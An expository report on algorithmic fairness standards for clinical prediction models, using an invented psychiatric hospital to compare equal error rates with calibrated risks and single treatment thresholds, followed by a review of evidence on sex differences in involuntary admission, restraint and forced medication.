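Supporters of equal error rates want a model to be equally accurate for men and women, judged by what later happened to the patients. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this standard, which they called "equalised odds", in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The model must flag men and women with the same outcome at the same rate, so its overall flag rates may differ only if the outcome is more common in one sex.

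Hardt and colleagues prefer equal error rates to equal prediction rates. If the event is more common in one sex, even a perfect model would predict it more often for that sex and so fail a test of equal prediction rates. They argue that such a model "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

### Two kinds of harm to individuals

Suppose a model predicts suicide attempts. If it misses a man who will attempt suicide, he may lose his best chance of help. If it flags a woman who won't, staff may watch her constantly or stop her from leaving the ward. Both harms are serious and fall on individuals, so flagging the same share of men does not make up for the harm to a woman who was wrongly flagged.

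Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, make this argument with a model that selects patients for preventive treatment of a deadly disease. The treatment has severe side effects, so being selected benefits only those who would otherwise fall ill. Suppose one group gets the disease more often because its members have less access to nutritious food. That inequality is unjust, but equalising treatment rates would take treatment from the group that needs it more. Weerts and colleagues conclude that equal error rates can be defensible if the records are accurate and mistakes are equally harmful in both groups. The second condition could fail in psychiatry. If restraint is more traumatic for people who have survived sexual assault, and more of the women on a ward are survivors, equal false positive rates would still leave the women worse off.

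Equal opportunity, the weaker version of the standard, requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues had in mind decisions such as loans, where people who would repay have the strongest claim. In medicine, the strongest claim belongs to patients who will have the event. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* discusses an intensive care model that warns of circulatory failure within 12 hours, and argues that extra false alarms are more acceptable than extra misses when a condition needs immediate treatment. It also recommends measures such as equal opportunity when a condition is more common in one group, because differences in prevalence do not directly affect them.

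But a model can meet the weaker standard and still raise more false alarms about one sex. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested a pneumonia model on 250 men and 250 women with the disease and as many without it. The model detected pneumonia in nearly equal numbers of men (205) and women (200), but it raised 73 false alarms about women and 55 about men. An unnecessary second look at an X-ray is a fairly small harm. If a psychiatric flag can lead to confinement, false alarms matter too, and the full standard fits better. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, adopts the full standard on the grounds that neither a patient's chance of detection nor the risk of a false alarm should depend on group membership.

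### Choosing thresholds from two curves

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to adjust an existing model to meet their standard without retraining it. Their method uses receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody, and they rise to 100% as the threshold falls until the model flags everybody.

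Suppose the invented hospital switches to a cruder model that gives every patient either a high or a low score:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 300 | 100 |
| High score, with the event | 165 | 55 |
| Low score | 700 | 900 |
| Low score, with the event | 35 | 45 |
| True positive rate if the hospital flags high scores | 82.5% | 55% |
| False positive rate if the hospital flags high scores | 16.9% | 5% |

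The method then has four steps:

1. Draw a ROC curve for each sex. With only two scores, each curve has a single point between its two ends, at the rates in the table.
2. Join the points with straight lines. The hospital can reach any point on a line by lottery. If it flags a random half of the high-scoring men, for example, both of the men's rates halve.
3. Find the combinations of rates that are possible for both sexes. These lie under both curves, so the best of them follow whichever curve is lower.
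4. Pick the combination with the least costly errors. If the hospital considers one missed event as bad as four false alarms, the best choice is where the two lines cross, at a true positive rate of 58.3% and a false positive rate of 11.9%.

To equalise the error rates, the hospital flags a random 71% of the high-scoring men, all the high-scoring women and a random 7% of the low-scoring women. It then finds about 175 of the 300 events, down from 220, and raises about 203 false alarms, up from 180. It finds 48 fewer of the men who will have the event and three more of the women, and raises 62 more false alarms about women.

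Real models produce many different scores, so the lottery usually affects fewer people. The hospital sets two thresholds for a sex, flags everyone above the upper one and nobody below the lower one, and draws lots for the patients in between. If the two curves cross at a good point, one threshold per sex is enough. Equal opportunity needs no lottery when scores are fine-grained, because the hospital only has to choose a threshold for each sex that gives both sexes the same true positive rate.

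Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would keep if it applied each standard across racial groups. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and equal prediction rates 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the lender had to predict as poorly for every group as it did for the group that was hardest to predict.

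Separate thresholds can also narrow a gap without removing it. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* reports a model that ranked patients about equally well within each sex, with an AUROC of 0.775 for women and 0.767 for men. With one shared threshold, it identified 61.5% of the reinjured women and 92.9% of the reinjured men. When the researchers used the threshold that worked best for each sex, their measure of the gap in error rates fell from 0.384 to 0.164, though both figures had wide uncertainty ranges.

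### Leaving a clinical decision to chance

The lottery in the invented hospital leaves 88 high-scoring men without a flag, and about 48 of them are later admitted involuntarily. If one of them asked why another man with the same score got a crisis plan and he didn't, his psychiatrist could only answer that the computer had chosen at random.

Weerts and colleagues point out that people expect reasons for a serious decision and expect similar cases to be treated alike. A lottery provides neither, and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. People accept some lotteries, such as a military draft in which everyone faces the same odds, or a random choice between options that nobody can rank. Neither justification applies to the hospital's lottery, because its odds depend on sex and the hospital already knows that the high-scoring men are at greater risk than the low-scoring women.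 The method also doesn't limit how many patients get random predictions, and in an extreme case every patient of one sex could get one.

The argument changes somewhat when places in care are limited. If an outreach team has only 200 places, each man who loses a flag frees a place for somebody else. Without such a limit, making the model less accurate for men does nothing for women. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend their adjustment only when a developer can no longer invest in better data and predictors.

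### Accurate risks can still produce unequal errors

The scores in the invented hospital were sound. In both sexes, 55% of high-scoring patients and 5% of low-scoring patients had the event, so flagging every high score would treat men and women at equal risk the same way. The true positive rate would still be 82.5% for men and 55% for women, because 35 of the men's 200 events and 45 of the women's 100 happened to low-scoring patients.

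To find out whether a hospital holds men and women to the same standard, an auditor should look at the margin, the level of risk at which the hospital starts to flag people. Error rates instead average over everyone above or below that level, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider this a fundamental problem with equal error rates. Economists call it infra-marginality.

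Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm with court records from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose the public would want to detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. Since victims of violence often belong to the offender's own community, both groups could end up worse off.

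Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined when the best possible predictions would have equal error rates. Only one of the patterns they studied guarantees this. In psychiatry, it would require an illness that is more common in one sex but looks the same in men's and women's records, and a model that ignores sex. The guarantee fails if women with the illness have different symptoms from men with it, or if the sexes differ in a risk factor. For example, if heavy drinking raised the risk of violence equally in both sexes, but more men drank heavily, even the best model would have unequal error rates.

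Hardt and colleagues constructed two populations with identical outcomes, groups and scores. In one, the most accurate score relies on group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, it relies only on a factor such as income that directly affects the outcome. The same gap in error rates appears in both, so an auditor may be unable to tell them apart.

### What a gap in error rates can still reveal

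Supporters of equal error rates reply to the infra-marginality objection that somebody has to bear the consequences of a model's uncertainty. In the invented hospital, nearly half of the women who will have the event look low-risk in the data, so with a single threshold they bear the consequences of the hospital's lack of better predictors. Hardt and colleagues want to move this "burden of uncertainty" to the organisation that uses the model, by making its overall results worse until it finds better predictors for the group it understands least. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives some support to the idea that better predictions would help, by proving that more accurate models have less of a problem with infra-marginality, both overall and within each group.

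Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that the incentive works. In Broward County, predictions were slightly better for Black defendants than for white defendants (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75), although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. A developer could even have equalised the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants barely better than guessing. This is a strong objection to comparing false positive rates alone. It is weaker against the full standard, which also compares true positive rates, because such poor predictions would miss many more of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

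A more modest position is that a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that a fair model can have such a gap and an unfair model can lack one, but that the gap can still be evidence of unfairness, depending on what else people know about the model and its use. Hardt and colleagues said much the same about their own measure. For example, pneumonia was equally common among the men and women in the pneumonia model's test, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the extra false alarms about women. The researchers also found that these false alarms relied unusually heavily on areas of the X-rays outside the lungs, which points to a fault in the model.

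### Errors that the record cannot show

An audit for equal error rates also treats the record as correct. If clinicians in the invented hospital had overlooked 50 women in need, and the original model had flagged 10 of them, the audit would count those 10 as false alarms. It would report a true positive rate of 60% for women, although the model had found 70 of the 150 women in need, or 47%.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tell developers to choose reliable outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of predicting arrests for violent crime, which police bias probably affects less than arrests for minor drug offences. A psychiatric developer could predict suicide attempts that needed hospital treatment instead of involuntary admissions, although clinicians still decide which injuries to record as attempts.

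Error rates are harder to compare for rarer outcomes, however. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, comes with a warning that a comparison of true positive rates depends on the number of events in the smaller group, not the number of patients. The test data for the Danish model included only 277 involuntary admissions. If half of those were women's, a gap of 11 percentage points between the true positive rates for women and men could be due to chance. Suicide attempts are often rarer still, so a hospital might need years of data to find out whether its model misses more women than men.

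Even an improvement in equal opportunity may do little for patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test feverish young children for urinary infections. Its developers had removed race as a predictor and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. The new version had more equal true positive rates for Black and other children, and changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly in favour of testing. Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the resulting care, using the costs of tests, treatment and complications. The average value barely changed. The gap in value between the groups fell by about half, but this change was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether more equal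 detection made the results of care fairer.

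## The case for accurate risks and one treatment threshold

If a man and a woman both have a 25% risk of an involuntary admission, they have the same claim to a crisis plan, regardless of the risks other men and women face. People who take this view want a model to estimate risk as accurately as possible for each sex, and a hospital to apply the same treatment threshold to everyone. They accept that flag rates and error rates will then usually differ between men and women.

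### Where the threshold comes from

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold from the consequences of the decision. Let B be the benefit of flagging a patient who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of flagging a patient who wouldn't. For a patient with risk r, a flag does more good than harm on average if

r × B > (1 − r) × H

A patient can expect to gain from being flagged when r is above H/(B + H). If B is four times H, the threshold is 20%. The formula does not include sex, so if B and H are the same for men and women, the threshold is the same too. A hospital that then uses a different threshold for each sex will flag some patients who can expect to lose by it, or fail to flag some who could expect to gain.

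The same trade-off gives a formula for net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients and t the threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, or a quarter at a threshold of 20%. For the 1,000 women in the invented hospital, the three versions of the model compare as follows:

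| Threshold | 50 women flagged (equal positive predictive value) | 150 women flagged (equal error rates) | 200 women flagged (equal prediction rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 30% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.014 |

As before, the 50 extra flags that equalise prediction rates make no net difference at a treatment threshold of 20%. At 30%, they produce a net loss equivalent to about seven correct flags per 1,000 women. The best number of women to flag therefore depends on the women's risks and how being flagged affects them, not on how many men are flagged.

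Comparing net benefit between the sexes is less informative, because even a perfect model's net benefit cannot exceed the group's base rate, which is 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women. At the 20% threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.10 for men and 0.0375 for women. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and concentrating on the group with the smallest figure. In the invented hospital that would be women, partly because fewer of them have the event.

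### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more radical argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

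| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet the algorithm fails tests for equal prediction rates, equal error rates and equal positive predictive value. Hedden considers eleven statistical standards, and the algorithm meets only one, calibration within each group. Since the algorithm is plainly fair to the people in both rooms, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

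Hedden also argues for calibration directly. If a score of 20% meant a real risk of 25% for men and 15% for women, a clinician would have to know the patient's sex to interpret it, and the model would in effect treat people differently because of their sex. Calibration therefore matters morally as well as technically. Hedden thinks it is probably not sufficient for fairness, though, and like Fleisher, he accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of a problem.

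*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even this one requirement. It argues that people do not consider an employer unfairly biased just because its assessments of applicants are not calibrated across groups, and that algorithms should be judged the same way. A reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other standards are not necessary for every system. But it argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that the standards may be necessary for some of them.

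In Hedden's example, a coin's label gives the chance of heads for that particular coin, while a patient's score is an average over people with similar records and changes with what the records contain. Hedden also stresses that sex, unlike the room a person is in, influences people's characteristics and behaviour and has a history of oppression behind it. His example shows that error rates can be unequal without unfairness, but whether that is true in a psychiatric hospital depends on facts about the hospital.

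### A test on heart disease

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, looked for a training method that would serve patients better than accurate risks and a well-chosen threshold. They used American insurance records for 3.25 million women and 2.55 million men to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease within ten years. Such predictions help doctors decide who should take a statin. The estimated rates of these events were 10.5% for women and 12.0% for men.

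They compared an ordinary model trained on everybody with separate models for each group, models penalised for performing unequally, and models trained to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. After they adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, none of the alternatives gave any group a higher net benefit than the ordinary model. A strong penalty for unequal error rates lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mainly because it pushed estimates towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again.

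This is good evidence that equalising error rates can hurt everyone, though psychiatry is a harder case because an involuntary admission depends much more on a clinician's judgement than a heart attack does. Follow-up also ended early for about 82% of the patients, so the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients with complete data. The ordinary model overestimated risk somewhat, so a hospital can't assume that standard training produces accurate risks.

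Developers can also train a model for a particular decision from the start. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduced a smoothed version of net benefit for this purpose. A model trained this way may be less reliable away from the chosen threshold, which matters if hospitals disagree about where to set it.

### When leaving out sex makes risks less accurate

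It may seem fairer to hide a patient's sex from the model. But suppose two kinds of record are each shared by 100 men and 100 women, and the threshold is 20%:

| Record | Men who have the event | Women who have the event | Estimate without sex | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 32 | 12 | 22% | Everyone |
| Second kind | 28 | 8 | 18% | Nobody |

Without sex as a predictor, the model flags 100 women whose risk is only 12% and misses 100 men whose risk is 28%. Each of these mistakes cancels out the benefit of ten correct flags. The model's risk estimates are accurate for men and women combined, but not for either sex separately.

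COMPAS, the American reoffending score, overstates women's risk relative to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 on the grounds that it made assessments more accurate.

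In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) measured how such errors affect medical decisions, though for race rather than sex. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model without race would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and screened about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

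If sex adds nothing once a model knows everything else about a patient, a developer can drop it without loss. Dropping it may also make little difference when other data reveal the patient's sex. Hedden considers the case where sex is the only information available. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in one room had a 10% coin and everyone in the other had a 30% coin, only a model that used the room could be calibrated. He would rather let the model use group membership than give up calibration.

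### When including sex harms a group

Adding sex usually makes a model more accurate overall, but it can make it less accurate for some of the people whose data it uses. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 people, with and without sex and age group:

| Group | Number | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
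|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

A comparison of all men with all women would have hidden the harm to women over 60 and men under 30. Both groups are small, but the same pattern appeared in test data.

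The usual cause is a model that is too simple. It might add one fixed amount to every woman's score and another to every young person's, even though being young affects risk differently in men and women. In an artificial example from the same paper, a condition affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. A model without age and sex predicts that nobody has the condition and makes 50 errors. The best simple model with age and sex makes only 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

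Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using a characteristic such as sex in a model. Each group's predictions should be at least as accurate as those from a model without the characteristic, and at least as accurate as those the group would get by claiming to belong to another group. Developers can check both conditions by training one extra model. The most common kind of model fell significantly short for at least one group in four of six clinical datasets when measured by error rate, and in five when measured by calibration.

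### When separate models help

A developer can avoid the problem of fixed adjustments by training separate models for men and women, so that each predictor has its own weight for each sex. This works best when a predictor is related to risk differently in men and women and there are enough cases of both. If an earlier self-harm episode raised women's risk slightly and men's risk greatly, a shared weight would be wrong for both. A flexible joint model could also learn this difference while still pooling the data on what the sexes have in common.

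The drawback of separate models is that each is trained on data from fewer people. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate models were sometimes the best option, but in one dataset these models raised the error rate by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. The researchers recommend testing a general model, a model that includes group characteristics and a separate model, then using whichever predicts best for each group.

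In an early large-scale example from suicide prediction, Gradus and colleagues trained separate models for men and women on Danish national registers in 2020. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention*, the AUROC was 0.80 for men and 0.88 for women. The later meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports that the study covered 279,286 people, with a true positive rate of 38.0% and a false positive rate of 3.3%.

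These figures show that the models could rank people by risk, but not that the predicted risks were accurate. Suicides made up 5% of the data because the researchers compared people who died by suicide with a sample of the general population. Suicide is far rarer in the whole population, so an uncorrected score would greatly overstate a person's risk. A good AUROC for each sex also does not show that separate models were worth having. That would require comparing them with a joint model on the same people.

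In 2021 the same group modelled non-fatal suicide attempts, with an AUROC of 0.89 for men and 0.91 for women, according to *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction*. *Explainable artificial intelligence models for predicting risk of suicide* (2024) tested four kinds of model on health records from Quebec, separately for each sex. After the researchers balanced the training data, the women's models identified 40–47% of suicides and the men's 31–38%, but only 11–19% of the flags on women were correct, compared with 19–25% of those on men. The models therefore appear to favour women if an auditor compares true positive rates, but men if the auditor compares positive predictive values.

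When samples are small, separate models for men and women can differ by chance. *Prediction of attempted suicide in men and women with crack-cocaine use disorder* describes two Brazilian models that started from the same 57 predictors. The selection procedure kept 27 for men and three for women, but the men's model was not significantly more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. The difference in the number of predictors is therefore weak evidence that attempted suicide has more causes in men. Even with large samples, separate models may not perform equally well for both sexes. Chakradeo and colleagues note that SCORE2, a European heart-risk score with separate versions for men and women, still performs differently by sex.

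### Accurate predictions of a biased record

The most serious objection is that a model can perfectly calibrate its predictions of involuntary admission and still misjudge who needs help. Suppose again that 150 in every 1,000 men and 150 in every 1,000 women need intensive help, but clinicians involuntarily admit 200 of the men and 100 of the women. Suppose also that, within each group, the chance of needing help is proportional to the risk of admission. A woman with a 20% risk of admission then has a 30% chance of needing help, while a man with the same risk has a 15% chance. If the hospital uses one threshold for admission risk, women must be twice as likely as men to need help before the model flags them.

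Including sex makes this worse, because it helps the model learn that clinicians admit women less readily. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed the general problem by training a diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses and checking it against a record that also included blood tests. Although the model used race, it underestimated risk for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to be diagnosed when they have the disease.

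Supporters of equal error rates face the same problem, and supporters of accurate risks also respond by recommending a better label. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against an outcome that is closer to the real need and equally well measured in each group. But psychiatry has no blood test that shows who needs intensive help, and a symptom rating by the clinician who decides on admission could have the same bias.

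Another remedy that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues discuss is to leave out predictors that reflect access to care more than health. Their example is a model that predicts health care costs as a stand-in for need, which can estimate need more accurately without demographic data. By the same reasoning, a developer who suspects that clinicians under-admit women might leave sex out of a model of admissions, even though the model would then predict admissions less accurately. The case for including sex therefore depends on how well the label measures need.

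### Coarse information about one sex

A model can also be calibrated while using very little information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. If Black and white applicants in each postal district default equally often, a bank that scores people only by district has calibrated scores. But because it ignores income and credit history, it can turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in districts with high default rates.

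The same thing can happen by accident. A psychiatric model with no information on recent childbirth could be well calibrated for women overall, yet give a woman in the first weeks after giving birth the same estimate as other women of her age and diagnosis. In the extreme case, the calibrated model that gives every woman in the invented hospital a risk of 10% would never flag a woman at a threshold of 20%.

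Measuring net benefit for each sex reveals the extreme case, because the women's net benefit would be zero, compared with 0.0375 for the original model. But an auditor can only make that comparison if a better model exists. If nobody has recorded the facts that distinguish high-risk women from the rest, both calibration and net benefit can look as good as the data allow. This is the strongest reason to also check error rates, because a low true positive rate for women may prompt someone to ask what the records are missing.

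### Treatments that affect men and women differently

The single threshold rests on the assumption that a flag's benefit (B) and harm (H) are the same for women and men. If a flag leads to a drug that can damage a fetus, it may do more harm to a woman who could become pregnant. If B is four times H, doubling H raises the threshold from 20% to 33%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this. They suggest, for example, that a court might set a higher threshold for detaining single parents, because detention harms them more. The same standard of expected benefit should then apply to all patients, and this can require different risk thresholds. In the drug example, the possibility of pregnancy is the relevant fact, and a separate threshold for all women would wrongly include those past the menopause.

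This reply keeps the principle but makes it much harder to apply. A hospital needs to know how well an intervention works for men and women at each level of risk, and the patients at highest risk are not always those whom treatment helps most. Pfohl and colleagues assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, which they estimated at 27.5% from randomised trials. A hospital without comparable evidence about crisis plans or closer observation is guessing at B and H. If it uses a single threshold, it is following a convention that assumes the effects are equal for men and women.

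If a hospital has too few places for everyone above the best threshold, raising the threshold for everyone gives the most total benefit, but the resulting losses may fall mainly on one sex. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* suggests moving the threshold for the worst-off group closer to the ideal, and plotting how much total benefit is lost as a result. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans about a similar choice, for a city with limited money for rides to court. Giving half the rides to Black residents, who lived further away, would keep 710 people out of jail instead of 730. Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail.

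## Do men and women with similar needs differ in admission and coercion?

If men and women are admitted at different rates because their needs differ, that gap is a poor reason to make a risk model flag them at equal rates. The choice between fairness standards therefore depends partly on whether clinicians treat men and women with similar needs differently.

Researchers can investigate this by comparing men and women whose records show similar diagnoses, symptoms and circumstances, or by giving clinicians written cases that differ only in the patient's sex.

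### Involuntary admission

Most of this research reports odds ratios. If 20 of every 100 women in a hospital are there involuntarily, the women's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.23 for men means that their odds are 1.23 times as high, so about 24 of every 100 men are there involuntarily.

That figure comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Walker and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.14 to 1.32. According to *Factors associated with involuntary admissions* (Maina, Rosso and colleagues, 2021), the meta-analysis covered 77 studies from 22 countries, and 23% of the patients were in hospital involuntarily.

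The direction of the difference between men and women varies between individual sources. The latest official figures for England, in NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26*, show 56,461 new detentions, although some providers sent incomplete data or none. Maina and colleagues studied 6,018 patients in 23 psychiatric units in Piedmont, Italy. Ali, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnicity and involuntary hospitalisation*, examined 18,569 first admissions to a large mental health trust in South London.

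| | Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2025–26 | Detentions per 100,000 people | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Piedmont, 2016 | Involuntary share of patients | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| South London, 2008–2021 | Involuntary share of first admissions | 34.3% | 35.1% |

The English rate was 13% higher for men, as it was the year before. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* (2025) cautions that such comparisons are valid only if the missing data do not bias them. The figures are also not adjusted for illness.

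In Piedmont, men's odds of involuntary admission were 1.56 times women's. Adjusting for age, nationality, diagnosis, mechanical restraint and length of stay reduced the ratio to 1.19, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.45, so there may be no difference. But restraint and length of stay come after admission. If staff restrain some patients partly because they were admitted involuntarily, comparing men and women with the same history of restraint removes some of the difference the researchers want to measure. The adjusted ratio is therefore a poor guide to how clinicians treat equally ill men and women when deciding whether to admit them involuntarily.

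In South London, by contrast, adjustment raised women's odds relative to men's. Women's odds were 1.04 times men's before adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were 1.11 times men's (1.03 to 1.19) after Ali and colleagues adjusted for age, ethnicity, deprivation, homelessness, migration, diagnosis and scores for symptoms and functioning. That is equivalent to about 37 in 100 women compared with 34 in 100 men with the same recorded characteristics. The researchers had not expected this effect and described it as very small.

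Another problem is that clinicians recorded some of this study's scores up to 28 days after admission, when they already knew whether the patient had come voluntarily. About 18% of patients had no score for aggressive or agitated behaviour, and 90% of them were voluntary. The analysis treated missing scores as a separate category, so it partly adjusted for whether staff had recorded a score, which was closely related to the type of admission.

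### Why the studies disagree

In the South London data, the direction of the gender difference depends on whether involuntary admissions are measured per resident or as a share of all admissions. The trust involuntarily admitted 3,548 men and 2,889 women. If the area has about as many men as women, the rate per resident was about 23% higher for men. But the ratio of men to women was even higher among voluntary admissions, so the involuntary share of admissions was slightly higher for women.

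Both calculations are correct. The rate per resident measures how often men and women are detained, while the share of admissions measures how often people who enter hospital do so involuntarily. If men tend to avoid services until a crisis, that share will be high for men even if clinicians treat everyone alike. A developer needs the rate among the patients the model will assess. For the Danish model, those are people leaving hospital after a voluntary stay, so neither figure gives that rate.

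*Exploring the associations between involuntary treatment and gender* (Silva, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) reports that involuntary admissions of women made up 6.4% of all 686 admissions to a Portuguese unit, and those of men 11.8%, or about 44 women and 81 men. These shares are easy to mistake for rates within each sex. If men made up 65% of the unit's admissions, the rate within each sex would be the same, about 18%. A larger Portuguese study of five psychiatric departments, *Factors associated with involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Portugal*, did find an association between being male and involuntary admission.

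Differences in diagnosis can also reverse a comparison between men and women. In South London, 59% of patients with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder entered hospital involuntarily, compared with 29% of other patients. Suppose that 70% of the men and 40% of the women in a hospital have psychosis, and that clinicians involuntarily admit 55% of men and 60% of women with psychosis, and 25% of men and 30% of women with other conditions. Women's rate is then five percentage points higher in both diagnostic groups, but the overall rate is 46% for men and 42% for women. Ali and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because some did not adjust for diagnosis and others included only one diagnosis.

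The type of detention also matters. The Welsh Government's *Detentions under Section 135 and 136 of the Mental Health Act* reports that women and girls accounted for 53% of the 571 detentions in Wales from April to June 2026. Police use these powers to take a person in crisis to a place of safety for assessment, and many such detentions do not lead to a hospital admission. The figures therefore do not contradict the higher rate for men in England, which covers detention under the Mental Health Act more broadly.

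Differences between hospitals can be much larger than those between the sexes. In Piedmont, the share of admissions that were involuntary ranged from 0.8% to 21% across units, and Maina and colleagues found no link between this share and a unit's size or location. If men were more likely than women to live near the units that used involuntary admission most, a regional comparison would show a gap between the sexes even if every unit treated them equally. The Piedmont analysis accounted for differences between units, which national totals do not.

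### Restraint, seclusion and forced medication

In hospital, whether men or women are more likely to be coerced depends on the measure. *Absolute and relative risk of mechanical restraint, forced medication, and seclusion*, a preprint, covers all 49,873 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations in Stockholm from 2012 to 2023. Staff used at least one of the three measures in 25% of them. After adjustment for age and calendar year, women's risk was 1.09 times men's, or roughly 26% against 24%.

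The Stockholm figure is not adjusted for diagnosis, which made a bigger difference than sex. The risk during a stay for bipolar disorder was 1.57 times the risk during a stay for alcohol use disorder. If more of the women had bipolar disorder and more of the men had alcohol use disorder, that could explain the whole gap between the sexes. A combined figure can also hide opposite differences between men and women in the separate measures.

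Mechanical restraint, in which staff strap a patient down, seems to be more common for men. *Involuntary psychiatric treatment in Reggio Emilia* (Pingani, Dragani and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at an Italian unit restrained 12 of 111 men and one of 89 women during involuntary stays. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because two more restrained women would have cut the ratio between the rates from about ten to about three. In an open-door unit described in *Prevalence and Predictors of Mechanical Restraint in Involuntary Patients*, staff restrained 10 of 41 men and two of 40 women. Among 182 patients in seclusion at two Paris hospitals, men had three times women's odds of also being mechanically restrained, according to *Characteristics and correlates of seclusion and mechanical restraint measures*.

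These three comparisons agree in direction, but none adjusts for patients' behaviour. Pingani and colleagues had no data on aggression or danger at admission. They suggest that staff may see men as more dangerous and restrain them sooner. This is plausible, but they did not measure staff perceptions, and the men may also have been more violent.

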